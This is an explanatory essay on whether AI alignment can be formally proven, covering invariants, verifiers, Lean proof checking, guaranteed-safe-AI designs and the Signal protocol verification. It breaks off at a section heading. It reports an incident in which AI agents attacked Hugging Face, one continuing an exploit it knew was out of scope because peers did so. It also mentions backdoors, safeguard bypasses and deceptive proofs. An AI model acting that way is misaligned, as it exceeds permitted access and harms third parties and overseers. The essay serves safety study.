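# Can lasting AI alignment be proven? Formal guarantees, complexity, and what could stand in for proof

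## What it would mean to prove that an AI stays aligned

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what the people it answers to intend, or to follow the values its developers meant it to have. Developers mostly work on this by rewarding the system for good behaviour, testing it for bad behaviour, and training it again. A formal guarantee would instead be a mathematical proof that the system, as modelled, satisfies a stated property in every case the model covers. Programmers have such proofs for some sorting routines, and control engineers have them for some controllers. Nobody has proved that a large language model is aligned, and researchers disagree about whether anybody ever will.

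Some AI policy proposals depend on whether lasting alignment can be proven. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could cause human extinction, wants AI development to stop until "the alignment problem has been solved". Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, quotes that demand and objects that it treats alignment as something people can settle once and for all. The question gained some urgency in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in what the evaluation organisation METR called a "misalignment incident". One agent wrote that the exploit was outside its intended scope, then carried on because the task was otherwise impossible and its peers were doing the same. A useful guarantee would have ruled out that behaviour beforehand in every situation the agents could meet, including those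 no tester had thought of.

### Proof and a record of passed tests

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, uses a sorting algorithm to explain the difference between testing and proof. If a tester runs the algorithm on ten million lists and every result is correct, the next result is likely to be correct too, but the algorithm could still fail on a list that wasn't tested. To prove that it works, someone has to show from the code itself that the output must be in order for every admissible list.

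The gap between the two matters in practice. TimSort, which Tim Peters wrote for Python in 2002, is the default sorting routine in Python, Java and Android, and so runs on billions of devices. De Gouw and de Boer recount that in 2013 a group of computer scientists tried to prove it correct and failed because it had a bug. TimSort cuts a list into stretches that are already in order, called runs, and keeps a record of their lengths. It is supposed to merge runs until each one is longer than the next two together. A condition like this, which stays true after every step once it is true, is called an invariant. TimSort needs this invariant because it sets aside only a small amount of memory for the record, and if the lengths grow that fast, there can never be enough runs to fill it.

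The code checked the condition only on the last three runs. Suppose the recorded lengths are 120, 80, 25 and 20, and a run of 30 arrives. Since 25 is less than 20 + 30, the program merges 25 and 20, which leaves 120, 80, 45 and 30. The last three now pass, because 80 is more than 45 + 30, so the program stops merging. But 120 is less than 80 + 45, and the program doesn't check that far back. The group built a list that used this flaw to crash TimSort. They then changed the code to check the last four runs and used a software tool to prove the new version correct for any input. The proof took more than two million inference steps and thousands of manual interventions.

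### The parts of an alignment theorem

Could a theorem do for an AI system what this one does for TimSort? Leike (2022), in *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?*, sketched a complete solution that ends with a proof of the statement "this system is fully aligned". Written out, a statement of that form has roughly this shape:

*In every course of events that the world model allows, the system, as described, meets the specification.*

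A verifier then accepts or rejects the claim. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) bases its research programme on the world model, the specification and the verifier. The description of the system should be added to this list, because proofs have gone wrong there too.

A proof is about a description of a system, and the running system may differ from that description. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes a binary search, a standard method for finding an entry in a sorted list, that Jon Bentley had proved correct and tested. It contained a flaw that went unnoticed for two decades. The program found the midpoint between two positions by adding them and halving the sum, which is correct for mathematical integers. But a computer that stores integers in 32 bits cannot represent a sum above 2³¹ − 1, so the search failed on lists of about a billion entries because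 the sum wrapped round to a negative number.

Neural networks have a version of the same problem. In theory, a network computes with exact real numbers, but on a chip it rounds after each operation. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1 in exact arithmetic but 0 in single precision, a common number format. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that current verification tools analyze the theoretical network, and they show that a tool's conclusion can be true of that network but false of the one in use.

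The specification states precisely what the system must or must not do. It is easy to get wrong, even for sorting. Requiring only that the output be in order is not enough, because a routine that always returned an empty list would satisfy that requirement. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. The corresponding additions are much harder to find for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, since people disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

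A proof about an AI's real effects has to assume a mathematical description of the environment, called a world model. Without one, a proof can relate a system's inputs only to its outputs, as Dalrymple and colleagues explain. That is enough to show that a chatbot never prints a certain word. To show that nobody comes to harm through the chatbot's advice, the proof must also cover what people do with the advice and what happens to them afterwards. The world model can leave out whatever doesn't affect the specification, and it can include explicit uncertainty. Engineers write such models by hand for aircraft controllers. Models of settings as open as an economy would probably have to be learned from data, and *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still presents learned models that permit formal analysis as a vision for the next generation of agents.

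The verifier is the procedure that decides whether a system is aligned. It is sound if it never approves a misaligned system, and complete if it never rejects an aligned one. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier that approves everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound. Ordinary testing is complete but not sound. If a tester searches for failures and approves the system when none turn up, a system with no failures will always pass, but so will a system whose failures the tester missed. Safety requires a sound verifier, even if it is incomplete, because approving a dangerous system is worse than rejecting a good one.

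People also don't have to follow the whole proof to trust it, because checking a proof is mechanical even when finding it is hard. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code can do the checking, so a person could accept a proof millions of steps long, even one that an AI system found, after inspecting only the checker. The person would still have to judge whether the description, the specification and the world model are right, because a proof checker can't test that.

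### Time, complexity and levels

The question whether an AI will *stay* aligned contains three demands that people often run together.

One requirement is that the guarantee holds at the millionth step as well as the first, while the system's memory and surroundings change, and perhaps after its makers retrain it. The standard for alignment may also change. Großmann observes that people's values shift over the years, and that widely used AI systems can help shift the values by which people judge them.

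Complexity is a separate problem from duration, because a proof about a large AI model might have to be enormous even if it covered only one second of operation. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody chose their values for reasons that a proof could cite.

The demand for nested alignment covers a model, the group of agents it works within, the firm that runs the group, and the society around the firm. Deriving a guarantee about a whole from guarantees about its parts is called composition, and it can fail. For example, a thousand trading programs may each stay within their owners' limits and still cause a crash by all selling in the same minute. Großmann claims that alignment does not generally compose, so people would have to establish it afresh at every level.

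Someone who says that no proof could cover decades of operation may actually be worried about the size of the network, or about what happens when many copies of it interact. We can find out how much of the difficulty comes from time alone by studying a system with almost no complexity and only one level.

### A controller that stays within bounds for ever

Let x(t) be the gap, in degrees, between a room's temperature and its target at minute t. Each minute a controller halves the gap. Draughts and sunlight then add a disturbance w(t), which may be positive or negative:

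x(t+1) = x(t)/2 + w(t), with w(t) always between −1 and 1.

The specification is that the gap stays between −2 and 2. Suppose that it does so now. Then:

1. x(t)/2 lies between −1 and 1.
2. Adding w(t) moves it by at most 1, so x(t+1) lies between −2 and 2.

If the condition holds at one minute, it holds at the next, and so on forever. Such a condition is called an invariant. This two-line argument covers infinitely many minutes and every possible sequence of disturbances, while simulating a billion minutes would take far more work and establish less. The proof that a property lasts forever can therefore be short.

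This small example contains every part of the theorem. The halving rule describes the system, the limit on w is the world model, the band from −2 to 2 is the specification, and anyone who can check the arithmetic can serve as verifier. Choosing the band is the part that takes thought. If the engineer had tried −1.5 to 1.5, the argument would have failed, because a gap of 1.5 can become 0.75 + 1 = 1.75, which is outside the band.

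If someone leaves a window open in January and w reaches 1.5, a gap of 2 can grow to 2/2 + 1.5 = 2.5, which violates the specification. The proof is still valid, but it assumed that w would stay within its permitted range, and that assumption was false. A single breach can also have a lasting effect. If the window is then closed and w returns to its permitted range but stays at 1, the gap falls to 2.25, then 2.125 and so on, without ever reaching 2. An engineer who knows about the window can prove a weaker guarantee, that the gap stays between −3 and 3, because 3/2 + 1.5 = 3. In general, limiting the disturbance to between −b and b guarantees that a gap that starts between −2b and 2b stays there.

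Because of that assumption, the length of time matters again. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proven over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and n is a thousand, this minimum is about 37 per cent. As n grows, the proof stays two lines long, but there is less reason to rely on it.

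An invariant can also be true and worth very little. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contains a model in which alignment is a proportion τ between 0 and 1 that changes at the rate

dτ/dt = T − τ(T + ηD),

where T is the effort that people put into verification, D is the pressure on the system to drift, and η sets how strongly drift acts. At τ = 0 the rate is T, which is never negative. At τ = 1 it is −ηD, which is never positive. So τ can never leave the range from 0 to 1, and the proof of this covers all time, just as the controller's does. Yet if people stop verifying (T = 0) while any drift pressure remains, τ decays exponentially towards zero, and it stays within the proven range all the way down. For a proof of lasting alignment, the invariant would have to be strong enough to imply the specification.

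### Four positions

The controller's state is a single number, and everyone agrees on the controller's purpose. Researchers who disagree about alignment proofs disagree largely about how much of this simplicity an advanced AI system could have.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proof is attainable and is the only way to guarantee safe and controlled artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Others argue that no short proof exists because trained networks and human values both contain too many particulars for a compact argument to capture. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, considers verification impossible in principle, even for a system that is safe. Agarwal reaches a similar conclusion about systems with open-ended inputs, partly using Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what no algorithm can decide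 about programs. Großmann would instead seek assurance from continuous monitoring of AI systems in use and from institutions that can respond when harm appears.

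## The case that proof is attainable and needed

Most engineering has to withstand accidents, which hit weak points only by chance. A very capable AI system working against its overseers would search for weak points, as would a person using such a system to do harm. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only a mathematical proof is good enough under those conditions, because no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible.

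Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in response to one prompt in a billion. Ordinary users will hardly ever type that prompt, but an attacker can run a program that searches for it, and needs to find it only once. Developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which makes bad answers rarer. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a theoretical result that if a process reduces bad behaviour without removing it, the model remains open to adversarial prompts. ChatGPT's release fits this result. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users got round its safeguards within a day, although OpenAI had spent months evaluating it. They add that whoever trains a model could plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that would be cryptographically hard for testers to detect.

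Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. This is good evidence that theory works better than trial and error, but weaker evidence for formal proof, since bridge builders reduced failures with calculations and safety margins.

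Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that a proof of safety must exist for any safe system. They base this on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every situation a set of axioms allows can be proved from those axioms. A computer has only finitely many states, so if no proof exists that it can never enter a forbidden state, some way to enter one exists, and a capable enough AI may find it.

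For a finite machine we can see this without Gödel. If we list every state the machine can reach from its starting point, either a forbidden state turns up or the finished list is itself the proof. But a memory of only 300 bits has 2³⁰⁰ states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So a proof exists for any machine that never reaches a forbidden state, but it may be too long for anyone to write down. Failure to find a proof also doesn't show that a system is unsafe. The plan is practical only if we can find proofs that a computer can store and check in reasonable time.

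### Why checking a proof is easier than finding one

Tegmark and Omohundro want AI systems to find the proofs. This works only because checking a proof takes much less ability than finding one, so people don't have to trust the system that found it.

To find out by hand that 8,051 is not a prime number, you would try one divisor after another until you reached 83. If somebody gives you the factors 83 and 97, you can confirm it with a single multiplication. It doesn't matter whether the factors came from a friend, a liar or a machine, because wrong ones would not multiply to 8,051.

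A formal proof is a list of lines in an exact notation. Each line must be an assumption or follow from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. One such rule allows anyone who has "A" and "if A, then B" to write down "B". Here is a proof about a lift:

1. If the door is open, then the motor is off. (Assumption about the wiring.)
2. The door is open. (Assumption.)
3. The motor is off. (From 1 and 2.)

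To check line 3, a program compares line 2 with the first half of line 1, symbol by symbol, and then compares line 3 with the second half. It needs no information about doors or motors. It goes through the list once, so a proof that is twice as long takes about twice as long to check. Because these comparisons are simple, a few hundred lines of code are enough for a checker. Tegmark and Omohundro mention one such checker for Metamath, a formal system that can express all of mainstream mathematics.

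Finding a proof is harder than checking one because the searcher has to choose each line. With two options at every step, there are 2⁴⁰ possible 40-step proofs, or about 1.1 trillion. If the searcher can guess a useful halfway statement, each half has only 2²⁰ possibilities, or about 2.1 million in total. Tegmark and Omohundro expect language models to be good at such guesses, partly because good programmers have an informal argument in mind for why each piece of their code works.

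They conclude that an AI may write the code and the proof but must not write the checker. If a deceptive AI submitted a false proof, the checker would reject it.

Real checkers need more care than this suggests. Much of the recent work uses Lean, a programming language for proofs in which a small core program, the kernel, checks the proofs. Lean also lets users define new notation, commands and axioms. As *AXLE* (2026) explains, these features create many ways for a file to compile without proving the intended statement. The crudest is to add the desired conclusion as an axiom. AXLE's strict checking tool therefore compares the theorem with a statement kept in a separate file and accepts only three standard axioms. But it assumes that the kernel has checked every definition already loaded, so, unlike other tools, it does not defend against code that adds unchecked definitions.

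*Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) describes how a large project can make its result easy to inspect. The theorem is a deep result about breaking functions down into waves. The project's members put everything needed to state it into one 170-line file, less than a hundredth of the whole project. Anyone who reads that file and trusts Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, can tell what the theorem means. A separate tool then confirms that the proof establishes the theorem as stated in that file, even if someone has hidden malicious code in the project.

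Checking can also take a lot of computation if a proof depends on a huge calculation. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) concerns the smallest number of multiplications needed to multiply two three-by-three grids of zeros and ones. The computation took about 478,000 processor-hours, or roughly 55 years on a single processor. To make it feasible, the researchers used compiled programs whose answers Lean accepts without a kernel check. To demonstrate the danger of this, they compiled a toy checker from an outdated definition, and Lean accepted a proof of "False", from which any statement follows. Tegmark and Omohundro's argument relies on a small checker that people have inspected, and a project can lose that advantage by taking shortcuts for speed.

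### Verified code in place of neural networks

The AI would write proofs that code meets its specification. Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four tasks: discovering an algorithm, writing the specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that the code does so. Machine learning already beats people at discovering some algorithms, such as those for translation. People would keep control of the specification, with help from AI. In 2023, writing the code and proving it correct were the hard tasks.

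They accept that the inner workings of a language model look far too messy to verify easily. Their answer, which they call controversial, is that the powerful systems people deploy would generally be ordinary code rather than neural networks. Developers would use networks to learn how to do something and then put that knowledge into code. A language model could write the code itself, much as a physicist can write down the law of a falling object without knowing how her own brain predicts where a ball will land. Alternatively, a second AI could use mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, to find the algorithm inside the trained network and convert it to code.

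Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance. They think neural networks are powerful because they learn so easily, and that ordinary code can run the finished algorithm just as well. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this technique among the approaches worth pursuing but is less optimistic, describing the conversion as also a form of capability reduction. A physicist can typically program a rocket-steering algorithm that she discovered, but she can't program exactly how she recognises her mother. If much of a general AI's ability is like recognising a face, the verified version will be considerably weaker than the network, and a company would have a commercial reason to deploy the network instead.

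The finished program would carry its own proof. George Necula proposed such proof-carrying code in his 1998 thesis, and Tegmark and Omohundro want to build chips that run only such code. Their example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. The design software would produce only designs with a proof of safety. The DNA synthesiser and the drones would also require proofs, so defenders would have several chances to stop the attack.

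This extends the proof into physical hardware, where it is hardest to obtain. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want sensors that detect tampering and erase a device's secret keys. They also recommend starting with properties that are easy to state, for example that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. As evidence that such basic work is needed, they note that for 15 years the code guarding against an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000.

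### Guarantees of different strengths

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a broader design called "guaranteed safe AI". A system can qualify if the verifier can show that each of its outputs, such as a route for a vehicle or a piece of software, meets the specification in the world model. How developers made the system doesn't matter, and nobody needs to understand its internals. People could then use a neural network without proving anything about the network itself.

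The design also allows for weaker guarantees than a full proof. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three components by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | None; the assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
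| Specification (0 to 7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | 10: a sound bound, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, the developer knows how much of the system's behaviour a finite search has left uncovered. At level 9, the verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, meaning that the probability under the world model is never higher than the bound. A proof that failure is impossible is the special case where the bound is zero. Level 10 also requires that people can read the proof, though Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 enough for formal proofs.

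A bound on probability can be useful where certainty is unattainable. If a verifier proves that a delivery drone has at most a one-in-a-million chance of hitting someone on any flight, the chance of at least one collision over 10,000 flights is at most 10,000 × 0.000001, or 1 per cent. A regulator could compare this bound with a limit the public has agreed on. Under the definition, the specification should reflect society's risk criteria, ideally after collective deliberation.

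Uncertainty about the world model enters the same calculation. Suppose the engineers are 99 per cent confident in the model behind the one-in-a-million bound, and the proof gives no guarantee if the model is wrong. The most they can claim for a single flight is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01,

which is a chance of about one in a hundred. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from doubt about the model. A better proof would hardly change the figure, while better evidence for the model could change it a great deal.

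Human behaviour is particularly hard to predict, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model can sometimes give a set of things people might do instead of a prediction. The verifier must then confirm that the system is safe for all of them. The thermostat proof treated draughts this way, assuming only that they stayed within a limit. For a self-driving car, the model might allow each pedestrian to move in any direction at up to three metres per second. The guarantee would be strong, but the car might hardly move in a busy street.

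In their sketch of a self-driving system, the car also has monitors that check, as it drives, whether the model's assumptions still hold. If those assumptions are about to fail, a backup system takes over and follows a smaller set of safety rules. Engineers can specify safety for the whole car even though nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. A rule about collisions refers to where the car and the pedestrian are, not to how the car's vision software works.

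Dalrymple and colleagues reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model by pointing out that every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world. Their method requires people to write those assumptions down. They also argue that an AI could reliably carry out complicated harmful plans only in a world predictable enough to model. This second argument applies better to deliberate plans than to accidents, which can happen without anyone predicting anything.

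Dalrymple was working at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research, when this design appeared. ARIA set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop it. The programme aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use a world model to assess the risks of another AI's proposed actions and let that AI act only within proven limits. The approach has some support beyond its inventors. *The Singapore Consensus* lists "guaranteed safety by design" among its research priorities, though it notes that sound models of the physical world remain hard to construct.

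### What a proof used to cost

For a long time the most obvious objection to formal proof was the amount of work it takes. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves speak of "gargantuan effort" in describing seL4, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use a computer's memory and processor. In the original paper, *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Klein and colleagues report about 8,700 lines of C code and about 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. The proof took around 20 person-years, of which about 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Ten people could do that much work in two years, though press accounts sometimes report it as taking 20 years.

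Even then, the proof covered only the C code and depended on the hardware and the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, working correctly. Another group had verified a C compiler, CompCert, which took six years according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. Because verification took so much work, it was practical for a company to verify a small, critical component but not the software around it.

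In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that AI would lower the cost of proof. They cited automatic provers, which could prove 56.5 per cent of Metamath's theorems in 2020 and 82.6 per cent in 2022, though people had already proved these theorems. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, with proofs in Lean, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports. Its successor, AlphaProof Nexus, has since resolved open problems in mathematics. A computer verified every one of these proofs, according to Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems*.

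There are similar reports from software verification. Lean FRO (2026), which develops Lean, reports that a proof about the programming language Move took 27 working days with AI help, compared with an estimated five to six months without it. Nobody did the work without AI to test that estimate. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents working in parallel moved the verified C compiler CompCert into Lean in six weeks. This was easier than the original work because the agents had an existing proof to translate.

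In *SafeJIT* (2026), one researcher guided AI agents that wrote a small engine for running JavaScript, the language of most web pages, together with a proof that the engine never crashes on any input. The proof applies to the finished machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. The engine also generates machine code while it runs, based on guesses about what kind of data a script will use, and stops using that code when a guess is wrong. The proof covers all the code it could generate this way. However, the specification requires only that the engine never crash, so an engine that always gave wrong answers could still meet it.

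### AlphaProof Code and the Signal protocol

The largest of these projects concerns the Signal protocol, which encrypts private messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. On 10 November 2026, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that agents from Google DeepMind had verified the protocol's core protections down to the machine instructions. A system called AlphaProof Code organised the agents, and the work took four weeks.

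The theorem is about libsignal, the Signal developers' software library for the protocol. The protocol's two main parts are PQXDH, which lets two people establish a shared secret even if one of them is offline, and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps changing the keys as they talk. Each message has a new key, and a thief who steals the current one can't work out earlier keys from it. Later the two phones exchange fresh secrets, which locks the thief out again if he no longer has access to the phone. The specification therefore has to state who could know what at each point in a conversation. Libnanews' *Signal* lists the properties as confidentiality, authentication and protection after certain kinds of compromise.

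People and AI models worked together to translate these goals into Lean, and human experts reviewed every specification, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). The agents also wrote a mathematical description of the processor and of how a program runs under Linux. They then proved the theorem in two stages, whose sizes Tom's Hardware gives:

1. About 1.2 million lines of Lean check the mathematical reasoning behind the protocol.
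2. About 5.3 million lines check that the compiled program, instruction by instruction, does what the specification requires.

These two figures add up to 6.5 million lines, but the summary of DeepMind's announcement gives "over three million". By either total, the proof is many times longer than seL4's, although line counts are a poor measure of difficulty when machines write the proof.

Libnanews reports that the theorem depends on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that readers have to trust or inspect for themselves. This is about 0.4 per cent of the total. The proof also assumes that the low-level cryptographic routines work as described and, as cryptographic proofs generally do, that some mathematical problems are too hard for an attacker to solve. PQXDH, for instance, protects the secrecy of messages against future quantum computers, but still relies on an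 older assumption to confirm who is at the other end.

To confirm that AlphaProof Code could tell correct code from buggy code, DeepMind's researchers put two old bugs back into a separate copy of the library. Both times, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This is reassuring, but catching two known bugs doesn't show that the specification would exclude every other flaw. The analysis found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of the protocol it covered, according to a Wired passage quoted in Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026).

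The guarantee covers only the library. If someone added code to the Signal app that secretly copied messages before encrypting them, the messages would no longer be private even though the theorem would still be true. Tom's Hardware gives this example, and Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* points out that the project didn't verify the whole mobile app.

We also don't know everything the work required. Xataka reports that DeepMind hasn't published the computing cost, and the four weeks don't include all the thinking that the proof needed, because the team could draw on earlier verification by Signal and its partners. One partner, the security firm Cryspen, had built formal models of PQXDH, and its *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes how the firm then worked on a newer part of the protocol from the start of that part's design. The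 Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* quotes Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind, via Wired, as saying there is "a long distance to go" before this works for all software.

Even with these reservations, the division of labour is close to the one Tegmark and Omohundro proposed. Agents wrote the proofs, Lean checked them, and people kept control of the specification. Chaudhuri told Wired that he wants to avoid a world in which AI sets its own exam and then sits it. When the agents reviewed their work, they marked about 1 per cent of the codebase for people to recheck. Tegmark's foundation is working with Signal and Lean FRO on a related public project, Signal Shot, which aims to verify both Signal's protocol and the code its programmers wrote for it.

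The DeepMind team spent most of its effort on specifications and writes that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". If this holds more widely, the work will shift to specifying what people want as proofs become easier to produce, and that was already the harder part of AI alignment.

### From encryption code to AI systems

A person who read one line of the Signal proof every five seconds, for eight hours a day, would need about three years to read all 6.5 million. Nobody has to, because Lean checks the proof. Sceptics therefore can't reject a proof about an AI system just because it would be millions of lines long or because no human could follow it. They have to argue that it would be too long for machines to find, store or check. Some proofs may well be that long, since 6.5 million lines is tiny compared with a list of the 2³⁰⁰ states of a 300-bit memory, but sceptics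 need a separate argument to show that proofs about AI systems are among them.

The Signal proof was feasible partly because people wrote libsignal to carry out a known design. They divided it into functions with particular jobs and had reasons to expect each one to work. The agents could turn those reasons into formal steps, as Tegmark and Omohundro had predicted for human-written code. Cryptographers had also spent decades working out exact definitions of secrecy and authentication.

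Nobody designed a trained network's parameters this way, and alignment has no comparably exact definitions. Proofs that take less effort make Tegmark and Omohundro's plan more realistic once there is ordinary code to verify and a specification to verify it against. But to build a general AI this way, somebody would first have to turn what a network has learned into such code without losing its useful abilities, and nobody has done that for a large language model.

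## The case that no short proof exists, and the comparison with physics

People who think a proof of AI alignment would be too long to find or store usually argue that a trained network consists of billions of separate details, with no simple principle behind them that a short proof could use. This is less obvious when compared with physics, where a few equations govern systems far more complex than any network.

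### The size of the theorem

Jan Leike led alignment research at OpenAI when he wrote *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* He describes two ways to keep AI systems aligned. Researchers could stay ahead for ever, finding new methods for each generation of AI in time, or they could find a solution that works once and for all. The second would have four parts:

1. A formal theory that defines alignment so exactly that a computer can check statements about it.
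2. A fair process for finding out what people value, which allows for those values to change.
3. Training methods that produce fully aligned systems.
4. Tools for proving that a particular system is aligned.

Leike thinks the first and last parts are probably the hardest. A theorem about a particular network has to include the network's parameters, and GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. At one byte each, the statement alone takes up 175 GB. The whole 6.5-million-line Signal proof takes up about a third of a gigabyte at 50 characters a line, so the statement of Leike's theorem would be more than five hundred times as long as that entire proof. This isn't a serious obstacle by itself, because an ordinary hard drive holds 175 GB and a computer can read it in under an hour.

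The number of possible inputs is a far bigger obstacle. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and accepts up to 2,048 tokens at a time. That gives 50,257²⁰⁴⁸ full-length inputs, or about 10⁹⁶²⁸, which Leike rounds to 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Even inputs of 20 tokens number about 10⁹⁴, so no computer will ever check them one by one.

But a proof doesn't have to go through cases one by one. For every whole number n, n² + n is even, because it equals n × (n + 1) and one of two neighbouring numbers is always even. In a table of a million random digits, however, there is no reason why the sequence 0123456789 should or shouldn't appear, so you have to search the table to find out. The 10⁹⁶²⁸ inputs make a proof impossible only if the network is more like the table than like n² + n.

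Some parts of alignment probably have no short proof. A chatbot that gives medical advice has to avoid dangerous combinations of medicines, and 2,000 medicines make 1,999,000 pairs. Some principles of pharmacology cover whole groups of pairs, but many dangers depend on the particular drugs. A proof that the advice is safe has to use those facts, so it can't be as short as the proof that n² + n is even for every whole number n.

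Leike gives further reasons for pessimism. The proof has to cover all possible inputs, most of which are random noise. The specification might itself be a neural network that has learned people's values imperfectly. In 2022 the best verification tools could prove only that small image classifiers keep their answer when someone changes a picture imperceptibly. Leike still hopes that researchers could come to understand every neuron in a model and use that knowledge to write a much shorter proof, though he expects this to be extremely difficult and to need a great deal of automation.

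### One insight or many rules

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, thinks there is no single discovery that would solve alignment, though some people hope a future AI scientist will make one. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (January 2025), he compared the problem to computer security, where protection comes from many imperfect layers and adopting a known remedy can take decades. Researchers found weaknesses in MD5, a method of making digital fingerprints of files, in 1996 and had practical attacks by 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020.

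Barak also doubts that good behaviour follows from a few axioms, such as Asimov's laws of robotics or Bentham's principle of utility. Countries use much more detailed rules. The US Constitution, laws and regulations run to hundreds of thousands of pages, and courts settle the contradictions between them. Large computer programs likewise need a detailed specification for each component, so that other components can rely on it.

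This is a good argument that no short specification exists, but a system with a long specification can still have a proof, as the Signal library does. One reader replied to Barak that an AI scientist might produce many insights instead of one. That reply looks stronger now that agents have written millions of lines of proof, each settling a small point.

Another of Barak's remarks gives a stronger reason to doubt that a compact proof exists. He suspects that the algorithms inside AI systems are inherently messy, so that any explanation simple enough to understand would hold in fewer than 99.999 per cent of cases. An explanation with a few exceptions can still help diagnose a fault, but a proof has to deal with every exception, and the exceptions may take up most of its length.

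*Why "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake* argues that alignment is a condition people have to maintain, like a marriage or a stable economy, and that nobody can solve the economy the way we solve 2 + 2. People and AI systems will both keep changing, so the adjusting will never end. But constant adjustment doesn't rule out proof, as the temperature controller shows. The economy lacks a known limit on the disturbances and a rule that is sure to correct them.

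*Bounded Alignment* (2025) considers the nature of general intelligence the most fundamental difficulty. An intelligent agent and its environment are both complex dynamical systems, with many interacting parts whose state changes over time, and the paper concludes that people who aim for perfect alignment underestimate that complexity. Physicists also study such systems, and they have very short laws for them.

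### Why the laws of physics are short

Newton's law of gravity fits on one line and applies to every planet, moon and falling apple. It is short partly because it leaves a lot out. In 1596 Johannes Kepler tried to explain why there were six planets, and why they were spaced as they were, by fitting the five regular solids between their orbits. Newton's law doesn't explain the number of planets or their spacing. An astronomer has to measure where the planets are and how fast they are moving before she can calculate where they will be next year. Physicists call these measured facts initial conditions.

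Symmetry also keeps the laws of physics short. They are the same in another galaxy as they are here, and the same tomorrow as today, so physicists don't need a separate law for each place and date. Locality shortens the laws further. In James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism, for example, what happens at a point depends only on its immediate surroundings, so the equations don't need a term for every pair of distant objects.

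Language models have something like this structure. The code that runs one can fit in a few hundred lines because it applies the same operations at every position in the text. Unlike physical laws, these operations aren't local, since an early word can directly affect any later one. But the main difference from physics is that we want to know whether a particular model is aligned. Two models, one trained to help people and the other to deceive them, can run on the same code and differ only in their parameters, which correspond to initial conditions. A short general law of neural networks would therefore not settle whether either one is aligned, just as Newton's law doesn't settle how many planets there are.

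*Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible* compares AI alignment with gravity. Gravity has worked every year so far, but that record also fits the theory that it will stop in 2027, or in 2028, and so on. We prefer the simplest theory, that it never stops, and for nature this is safe enough in practice. The essay argues that we can't assume the same of a language model, whose behaviour so far may fit a misaligned rule as well as an aligned one. It attributes this to the learning algorithm. This is a good reason not to trust a record of good behaviour, but it is a weaker argument against proof, because a proof would start from the model's parameters instead of a rule guessed from its past answers.

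### What short laws leave unanswered

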